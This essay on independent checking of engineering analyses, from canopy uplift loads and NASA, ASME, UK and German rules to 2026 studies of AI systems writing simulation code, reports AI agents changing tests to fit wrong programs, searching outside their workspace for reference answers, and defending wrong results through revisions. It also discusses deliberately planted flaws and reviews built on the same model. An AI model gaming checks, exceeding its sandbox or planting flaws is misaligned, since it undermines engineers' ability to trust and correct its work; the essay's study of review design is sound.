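Suppose designers forget uplift on one canopy in ten. A reviewer who only checks the designer's list will miss it too, so the risk that both miss it stays at 10%. A reviewer who writes a list independently and is equally reliable lowers the risk to 1%. Two engineers who learned from the same books fall between these figures. If the reviewer forgets uplift in half the cases where the designer does, the risk is 5%. Someone from outside structural design, such as the person who schedules the trains, may add more to the list than a second structural engineer would.

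The reviewer can use a scheme from NASA (2024) to decide when a second model is worth the money. The scheme combines the worst consequence of a wrong decision with the share of the evidence that comes from the model. A case is in the top band if a failure could kill someone and the model carries at least as much weight as the test data. NASA uses the scheme to decide how strictly to apply its modelling standard, but the same two factors are the right ones for deciding on a second model. The canopy is in the top band because it stands over passengers and nobody has tested one like it.

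### A test on the finished canopy

The cheapest useful test is to load one bay of the roof with 1.5 tonnes of sandbags, the weight of the design snow, and measure how far the edge drops. It needs a crew, a surveyor and a night with the platform closed. Suppose the model predicts 28 mm and the surveyor measures 40 mm.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard for judging such a difference, V&V 20. It was written for fluid flow and heat transfer, but the arithmetic works for a roof. The engineer estimates the uncertainty from the numerical solution, from the inputs and from the measurement, here 0.5, 3 and 2 mm, and combines them:

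u = √(0.5² + 3² + 2²) = 3.6 mm

The 12 mm difference is more than three times this uncertainty, so the mesh, the known inputs and the surveyor's level are unlikely to explain it. The model is too stiff. Foundations with the low stiffness used in the bounding case would add 11.5 mm under this load, so they are the obvious candidate, although a slipping bolted joint could have the same effect.

The test covers only the conditions on the night it is run. Sandbags press down, so the small front bolts carry no tension, and the roof would pass the test with those bolts missing. To test the bolts, the crew could push up under the free edge with a jack, where a force of 12 kN produces the same moment about the column as the full unfactored wind. Strain gauges beside the weld could measure the stress range as trains go by, but only at current speeds. Any test on the finished canopy also comes when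 changes cost the most.

### What existing rules require

None of the rules described here explicitly requires the reviewer to write a list independently of the designer. Each covers part of the procedure.

NASA's modelling standard grew out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, according to its handbook. The current edition, NASA-STD-7009B, requires a record of every assumption, the reason for it and its consequences, and the source of each input. If someone uses a model outside the conditions for which it has been checked, the results must carry a warning that states how far outside those conditions it was used.

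NASA's standard only recommends recording the significant effects and scenarios that the uncertainty analysis leaves out. It doesn't require a technical review either, but if one takes place, the analyst has to record and report the findings. The standard defines eleven factors for grading a model and its results, usually from 0 to 4, but sets no minimum grade. For the top grade in technical review, independent reviewers have to reproduce the results.

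Verification can't fill the gap. NASA defines part of it as checking that the model contains everything in its design "and nothing more", so if the canopy's design documents never mention uplift, a model without uplift passes this check. Someone should catch the omission earlier, when judging whether the concept behind the model addresses the problem. NASA allows no credit for agreement with tests until someone has made that judgment, but it doesn't require that person to first describe the problem without the designer's help.

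ASME's standard for solid mechanics, V&V 10, also starts from the model's intended use and a description of the relevant physics. NASA's reference list gives the 2006 edition, which ASME revised in 2019. The standard is a framework for the people who develop and test the model, and it does not specify who else should check their description of the physics.

Nuclear engineers list the physics more systematically, in a *phenomena identification and ranking table*. A panel of specialists first agrees on one accident scenario and one result that matters, such as the highest fuel temperature. The panel then lists every physical process that could affect this result, and ranks each by its importance and by how well anyone understands it. A process that is important and poorly understood needs more testing or a wider range in the analysis. For the canopy, air flow around a standing train could be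 one such process. The list doesn't depend on any one model, but the people who built the model may sit on the panel. The method also takes several specialists away from their work for days.

National Highways' *CG 300* (2025) sets out detailed UK rules for independently checking road structures. It sorts the structures into four categories by complexity, cost and the consequences of failure. In the lowest two, another engineer from the design team may do the check. In category 2, the check team may belong to the same organisation. In category 3, a separate organisation must build its own models, and the two teams may not exchange calculation sheets. They may compare results as they go, which reduces later disagreements but makes it easier for one team to move towards the other's answer.

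However, both teams work from the same criteria. Before the detailed design, the designer submits an "Approval in Principle", which records all the design criteria. The checker also signs it and must then follow it in the check. In Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate*, the signatories certify that the structure was both designed and checked to that document. Two separate firms using separate programs could therefore follow the rules exactly and both leave out the uplift.

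The checker can object to the agreed criteria, because National Highways requires a report on any part the checker thinks should change. The designer also has to consider risks throughout the structure's life, from construction to demolition, and state any assumptions about the construction process that significantly affect the design. The authority that approves the criteria doesn't review calculations, even if the designer sends them. It therefore considers what the analysis should contain without the distraction of a model, although it starts from the designer's proposal.

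These clauses come from version 0.2.1, which National Highways has marked as superseded. IHS's catalogue entry, *Technical approval of highway structures*, lists the earlier version 0.1.0 as current. Version 0.1.0 also includes the shared criteria, since Highways England's *Technical approval of highway structures* (2021) has the designer agree them with the checker before submission.

A canopy at a British station would probably come under the railway's own rules instead. Network Rail's *Engineering and Architectural Assurance of Building and Civil Engineering Works* (2021), which a newer standard is replacing, covers buildings and civil engineering works on the network. Network Rail requires the designs of permanent works to account for temporary conditions, so the list of conditions to check would include the half-built canopy.

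In Germany, each state has its own building rules. Under Bavaria's ordinance, the *PrüfVBau*, a checking engineer (*Prüfingenieur*) examines the "completeness and correctness" of the structural calculations. Checking completeness includes looking for omissions, so this is closer to a requirements-side review than anything in the British or NASA rules. The *Prüfingenieur* acts for the building authority, which gives some distance from the designer, while a similar expert, the *Prüfsachverständiger*, works for the client. According to FIM Portal, a German government service, checking engineers also supervise construction against the calculations they have checked, so they may notice when a foundation differs from the one in the model.

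The duty to check completeness doesn't prescribe a method. An engineer can meet it by looking for gaps in the submitted calculations, without making a separate list. The duty also doesn't apply to every structure. Bayern (2013) explains that smaller buildings, and structures that aren't buildings, do not always get an independent check, so their designers need a special qualification.

A reviewer can add the missing step without waiting for the rules to change. Under the British procedure, the best time is just before the checker signs the Approval in Principle, when there may be no finished model yet and adding uplift to the criteria takes one line in a document. If the checker spends half a day writing their own list of criteria before reading the designer's, all later work, including the independent model, will be based on both lists.

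## When an AI system builds or checks the analysis

The British and German rules are written for an analysis that one engineer prepares and another checks. AI systems can now do part of either job, and several 2026 studies measure how well they do it. The highest scores come from tasks that state every support, load and material value. These scores measure how reliably a system follows a specification, but not whether it would notice that the specification leaves out a hot pipe.

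### Writing and testing a program from a complete specification

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports a November test of 15 language models on 17 tasks. Each task was to write finite element software, such as a program that calculates how a thin plate bends or how a solid block vibrates. The instructions described the physical problem and the numerical method, and gave the loads, supports, material parameters and solver settings that the task needed. The researchers ran each finished program on fixed inputs and compared its output with a reference program's.

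When models had one attempt and could not run the code, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 87.1% of trials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each reached 82.4%, and the weakest model reached 32.9%. Success rates varied at least as much between tasks as between models. Fourteen of the 15 models solved one meshing task every time, but only 4 of 75 trials succeeded on a task about the mathematics of one type of triangular element.

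An average success rate also hides how much a model varies from one attempt to the next. The researchers gave each model five trials per task. If c of the five succeed, the chance that three trials picked at random are all correct is

c(c − 1)(c − 2)/60

If three of five trials succeed, the chance that three trials drawn from the five are all successes is 6/60, or 10%, although any three must include at least one success. Six of the models also worked as agents that could run their code and revise it. In the simpler of two set-ups, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of producing at least one correct program in three attempts, but a 77.1% chance that all three were correct. An engineer without a reference program can't tell which attempts are correct.

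The models also wrote tests, which counted as successful only if they accepted the reference program and rejected programs with known faults. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 82.6%. Claude Fable 5.1, which was best at writing the programs with a score of 87.1%, scored 49.9% on tests. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs only 54.1% of the time but came third on tests with 74.3%. The two tasks are scored by different rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the change in ranking shows that a system that writes good programs isn't necessarily good at checking them.

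When the six agents checked their own work, many errors got through. In 1,020 runs they submitted 926 programs, and 249 of those (27%) were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues had language models sort the weaknesses in the agents' checks, and one wrong program could show several:

| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of the 249 wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Tested too few shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% |
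| Relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have | 70.3% |
| Test shared an error or unproven assumption with the program | 28.5% |
| Changed the test, or its interpretation, to fit the program | 12.0% |
| Changed the program after the last test | 6.0% |
| Allowed errors too large to matter as a test | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program then failed on a distorted mesh. Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected answers, so its tests passed. A reviewer who enters the designer's load cases into a second program has the same problem. The percentages are approximate because the three models that first sorted the 249 cases agreed completely on only 104, and a fourth model decided the rest.

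### Models that run but are wrong

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, August 2026) tested language models on a task closer to an analyst's daily work. Each model read a description of a mechanical system, such as a row of hanging balls that knock into one another, and had to build a simulation of it from bodies, joints and springs. The descriptions supplied the masses, dimensions and stiffnesses. Each model attempted 50 systems made of rigid parts, with 20 sets of parameter values for each system.

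Averaged over the eight best open-weight models, which anyone can download, 9.9% of the simulations did not run to the end. Another 17.1% ran but failed the benchmark, and the researchers describe these as containing physical errors that are hard to detect. That figure is probably a little high, because a language model also failed if it had not picked every necessary component from a list beforehand. A narrower measure is the share of simulations that ran but computed the wrong motion. Both can be worked out from the published success rates:

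| | Did not run | Ran but failed the benchmark | Ran but computed the wrong motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight best open-weight models | 9.9% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 3.6% |

The stronger models make fewer errors of both kinds. Their simulations almost always run, but some still produce the wrong motion. The open-weight models produced about 1.3 wrong motions for every simulation that failed to run, while Claude Opus 4.8 produced 12 for every failure. A clean run is therefore weaker evidence of a correct analysis than it used to be, because nearly all the remaining errors occur in simulations that run. In CFDLLMBench (2025), an earlier benchmark for fluid flow, most cases also ran, but only 34% succeeded.

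Some of the errors are in the positions of objects. In one task, a language model has to place a table on the ground, with the origin of the table's coordinates at the middle of the tabletop. The correct height for the origin is the height of the feet plus half the thickness of the top, but many models raised the table by the height of the feet alone. In a structural model, a similar error could leave a gap under a column or push the column into its foundation.

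Gerstmayr and colleagues report that the best model exposed about as many human errors in the benchmark's task descriptions and reference simulations as it made itself on the rigid-part tasks. This is a good reason to let an AI system check an analysis for wrong entries, whoever prepared it.

### When the system has to find or supply the assumptions

Real requests leave out more of the information an analysis needs. The agents that modelled a shelf bracket from one photograph had to guess the wall, the load and the steel, and other agents made up properties for materials they could not look up. Reading an engineering drawing is somewhat easier, because the drawing contains most of the information and the system only has to find it.

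*VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a drawing and a short text into a script for the program Abaqus. The system first reads the drawing and writes a structured list of nodes, members, supports and loads. It scored 0.600 out of 1 for detecting supports, the best of the seven systems tested. GPT-5 scored 0.542.

In the second stage, VFEAgent writes the script, and the researchers scored supports and loads separately:

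| System | Supports | Loads |
|---|---|---|
| VFEAgent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Grok-4 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-3-Max | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Every general-purpose model did worse on loads than on supports. Zhang and colleagues do not define how they calculated these two scores, so 0.39 could mean that loads were missing, misplaced or the wrong size. VFEAgent's perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because its second stage works from the list its first stage wrote. A support that the system misreads on the drawing can therefore pass into the script without any further error.

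*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, June 2026) follows one researcher through a harder problem. The researcher had studied electrical engineering but had no training in fluid flow or heat transfer. With help from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the researcher modelled a furnace in which methane deposits graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, on copper foil. Asking for the whole model at once never produced a simulation that converged. Building it in six stages worked, but two kinds of silent error appeared.

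Chiang and He call the first a *false summit*, a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. The gas in this furnace warms from 300 to 1,273 K, so its density falls to about a quarter and it speeds up. The flow carries methane along at a rate that depends on the density ρ, the velocity u and the methane fraction Y, and the correct term in the equation is

∇·(ρuY)

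The AI-written models used ∇·(uY), which leaves out the density. In a steady flow, ∇·(ρu) is zero because as much gas leaves any small region as enters it. If the methane is evenly mixed, the correct term, ∇·(ρuY), is therefore also zero and the mixture stays even. The term without density equals Y∇·u, which is positive wherever the gas speeds up, so the equation removes methane that nothing has consumed. In one of these models, the methane fraction fell to about 27% of its inlet value, which looked just like consumption by the reaction at the copper.

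In another analysis that seemed finished but wasn't, the model left out a term that slows the growth as the copper fills up, and it had other errors. The copper filled about 200 times too fast. Through three revisions, the AI agent defended the results instead of finding the errors. It compared the speed of the reaction with the speed of the gas, which is a reasonable kind of physical argument.

The second kind of error is *silent drift*, in which an unchecked value passes from one stage to the next. An inlet speed of 14.6 m/s survived 13 prompts before the researcher found that it should be 3.45 m/s. The correct value takes a few minutes by hand. The gas enters at 100.5 cm³ per minute, measured at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. In the furnace tube the pressure is 950 times lower and the inlet temperature is 300 K, so the flow expands to

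100.5 × 950 × 300/273 ≈ 105,000 cm³ per minute

Dividing the volumetric flow rate by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm² gives 3.45 m/s. The wrong value seems to have come from using the furnace temperature of 1,273 K instead of 300 K, which gives 14.6 m/s.

The researcher's best protection was to set a numerical test for each stage before building it. The false depletion fails one of these tests, which required the methane to stay evenly mixed while the reaction was switched off. Adding instructions from the scientific literature cut the number of prompts in the last stage by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude, but both kinds of error still occurred. This is a single case with a beginner in charge, so it shows that such errors happen but is weak evidence of how often.

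### What the proposed safeguards test

Developers have proposed several safeguards. Some test whether an assumption is *present* in the model, and others test whether something is *adequate*, which always means adequate compared with some standard:

| Safeguard | Tests the presence of | Tests adequacy against |
|---|---|---|
| Intake checklist | An answer to every question | Nothing, unless someone checks the answers |
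| Stability check | Enough supports to stop free movement | Nothing |
| Range check | A value that is physically possible | Broad limits only |
| Step-by-step check | Every planned support and load | The approved plan |
| Separate tester | Required outputs | The written specification |
| Fixed acceptance rules | Required diagnostics | Numerical limits set in advance |

None of them compares the supports and loads with the actual plant room.

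An intake checklist comes before any modelling. In *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026), a language model without one was asked to model a cube under compression. It immediately wrote a 193-line script for a 10 mm steel cube with its bottom face fully fixed, although the request had not specified the size, material or support. MarkovSim's intake agent instead asked seven questions, including how large the load was, whether the bottom face should be free to spread sideways, and whether it was right to leave out gravity. An engineer can correct such assumptions in a minute at this point. But a completed checklist can still miss a load, because an engineer who has forgotten the hot pipe would answer the question about loads with only the weight of the pump.

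In October the researchers tested MarkovSim, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six standard problems with published answers, three times each. Sixteen of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the engineer and reviewed the work 134 times. It made 27 corrections, all about engineering intent, such as the direction of a load, rather than operating the software. This suggests that a human reviewer's time is also better spent on intent.

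In one failed run, the reported stress had the right size but the wrong sign, which swaps tension and compression. Both layers of automatic checks and the stand-in engineer missed the error. Lei and colleagues did not test a version without the checklist, so the 16 successes don't show how much the checklist contributed. It is also easier to overlook something on a job where another contractor holds half the information than on a standard problem.

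VFEAgent then automatically checks that the data has the right format, that the supports stop the structure from moving freely, that the material values are plausible, and that every dimension marked on the drawing appears in the model. The pump bracket would pass all four checks. It has a valid support, a plausible steel and the right dimensions, and the pipe isn't on the bracket's drawing, so the dimension check wouldn't cover it. The support check mostly finds an error that would stop the solver anyway. It can't distinguish a rigid wall from a soft one, because both prevent free movement.

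Acceptance rules apply after the solver has run. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system in which a language model sets up a flow simulation, interprets the results and proposes what to do next, but ordinary program code decides whether to accept the result. For each type of flow, the code compares measured quantities with fixed limits. The paper also applies the same idea to a finished simulation of air flowing past a cube. The run had ended normally and the average drag had settled, but the result did not qualify because the swings in the sideways force were still growing.

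Oza and colleagues then replayed 36 recorded simulation states, some with faults they had added deliberately. When the language model judged from the evidence alone, it accepted 12 of the 13 detectable faults in all three repeats. When fixed rules decided, they accepted none of them. The two set-ups also used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. A simple fixed rule reached the same verdicts as the second set-up without any language model, so the experiment is good evidence for the rules and against letting this model decide. But the count covers only detectable faults. A rule that mass must be conserved can't reveal that the inlet speed is wrong, since a flow at the wrong speed also conserves mass.

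CFD Forge has a third verdict, "inconclusive", that would also be useful in structural programs. In one session, the task was to check whether the result depended on the mesh. The language model refined the mesh and proposed accepting the result, but the code blocked this because nobody had set a limit on how much the result could change. A structural program could likewise return "inconclusive" whenever the reviewer's list contains a load that no case in the model covers.

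A separate tester gave the best results in the November study. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs. Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the source code or Astra's reasoning, and decided when to submit. The chance that three attempts were all correct was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra in single attempts. When the roles were reversed, Astra found an error in Fable's program that comparison with an exact solution had not revealed. The program matched the exact solution for one simple deformation to about eleven decimal places, but when Astra shifted every point on the edge of the part by the same amount, a point in the middle did not move with them.

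Besides the separation, the pair had the advantage of being able to run and revise code, which the single attempts could not do. The study did not run either Astra or Fable as a lone agent, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having two agents. Both also worked from the same complete specification. If the specification had left out a load, the tester would have had no reason to ask for it.

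### Why a deliberate flaw is different

The systems in all these studies were, as far as anyone can tell, trying to complete the task. A *deliberate flaw* is an error that someone puts into an analysis on purpose or knowingly leaves in. The false certificates for rocket parts, which continued for 19 years, are a human example. An AI system might introduce or leave in such a flaw because someone instructed it to, or because its training rewarded getting results accepted more than getting them right.

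A review's success with honest mistakes doesn't predict how it will do here. If honest mistakes come in several kinds, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the review catches a fraction d₁, d₂ and so on of each kind, its overall detection rate is the average

D = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …

Suppose 90% of honest mistakes are of a common kind that the review catches 95% of the time, and the other 10% are of a rare kind that it catches 10% of the time. The overall catch rate D is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 86.5%. But if someone who knows the review chooses a flaw to evade it, the rate that matters is the lowest of the d values, here 10%. Testing the review on a thousand more honest mistakes would make the estimate of D more precise, but D would still overstate how often the review catches flaws chosen this way.

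Honest mistakes also leave signs that a reviewer can't count on finding when a flaw is deliberate. They tend to vary between attempts, as the gap in Claude Opus 5's scores shows, so running a system three times and comparing the results exposes some of them. They also often produce contradictions, like the two forces on FIGG's calculation sheet that could not belong to the same model.

Experiments with planted faults are closer to the problem. The tests in the November study had to reject programs known to be faulty, and the CFD Forge team deliberately altered its recorded diagnostics. Oza and colleagues mention another system, AI CFD Scientist, whose developers planted 16 failures to test a check based on images of the flow. But the researchers chose the faults in advance and did not adapt them to a particular reviewer. In the November study, the model writing the tests also had a complete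 specification to compare the program with.

In a better measurement, one team that knows how the review works would plant flaws in some of the models, and a second team would review all the models without knowing which are sound. The set must include sound models, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Hamdi and colleagues guarded against this in their scoring by requiring each test to accept the correct program.

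Their study also contains two small signs that a program can pass a check and still be wrong. In 30 of the 249 wrong programs, the agent had responded to a disagreement between the program and a test by changing the test or its interpretation, and left the program as it was. Kimi K3, for instance, replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong one. In preliminary runs, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, and the researchers then isolated the agents. Neither observation shows that an agent meant to deceive anyone about an engineering result. But a passed check is weaker evidence that the result is right when the agent treats passing as the goal.

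### A reviewer built on the same model

A second copy of the same AI system can review the analysis in minutes for a few dollars, but it may catch far fewer errors than an independent reviewer. For the station canopy, an independent reviewer would cut the risk of missing the uplift load from 10% to 1%. If a second copy misses the uplift in nine out of ten cases where the first copy missed it, the risk falls only to 9%.

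The figure of nine out of ten is an assumption, but a high figure is plausible because the two copies had the same training. If the first copy learned from tutorials to fix every bracket rigidly to the wall, the second did too. The 28.5% of wrong programs whose tests shared an error with the program are indirect evidence. But the same agent wrote both the program and the tests with its earlier reasoning in view. A fresh copy would not see that reasoning, so it might share fewer errors.

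Using another company's model should help, though models from different companies were probably trained on many of the same textbooks. The November study paired models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No pair used the same model in both roles, so the results don't show how much the difference in makers contributed.

The worry is greater with deliberate flaws. If training has given a model a tendency to let certain flaws through, every copy may have it, and a hundred approvals from copies are worth little more than one. A second copy can still catch slips that vary from run to run, but it shouldn't count as the independent review.

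### What a requirements-side review still offers

Comparing the canopy model with the reviewer's list shows that uplift is missing, whether the designer forgot it, an AI agent copied a pattern from another roof, or someone left it out on purpose. The reviewer doesn't have to guess anyone's motive or judge how trustworthy the rest of the model looks.

This works only if the system that builds the model does not write the list or see it before submitting the model. After dating their own list, a reviewer can ask a different AI system for loads they may have forgotten. Any suggestion that the brief, the code or the site supports improves the list, and a bad one takes a few minutes to reject.

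The reviewer also asks for a reason for every difference, and needs to be stricter with an AI system than with a colleague. The agent in the graphene study gave good physical arguments for wrong results three times in a row. The reviewer should therefore settle each difference with evidence that the system could not have written itself, such as the contractor's drawing of a sliding joint or a measurement taken on site.

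The list doesn't show which of its values are false, so the reviewer still has to trace the entries that affect the result most, and should rank them without relying on the system's own figures. It also helps to trace some entries picked at random, so that nobody can know beforehand which ones will be checked. If one of fifty entries is false, tracing ten at random has a 20% chance of including it, and tracing all fifty is certain to include it. Tracing exposes a false value only if the source is genuine, so a test on the delivered steel or the finished canopy is better evidence than another document.
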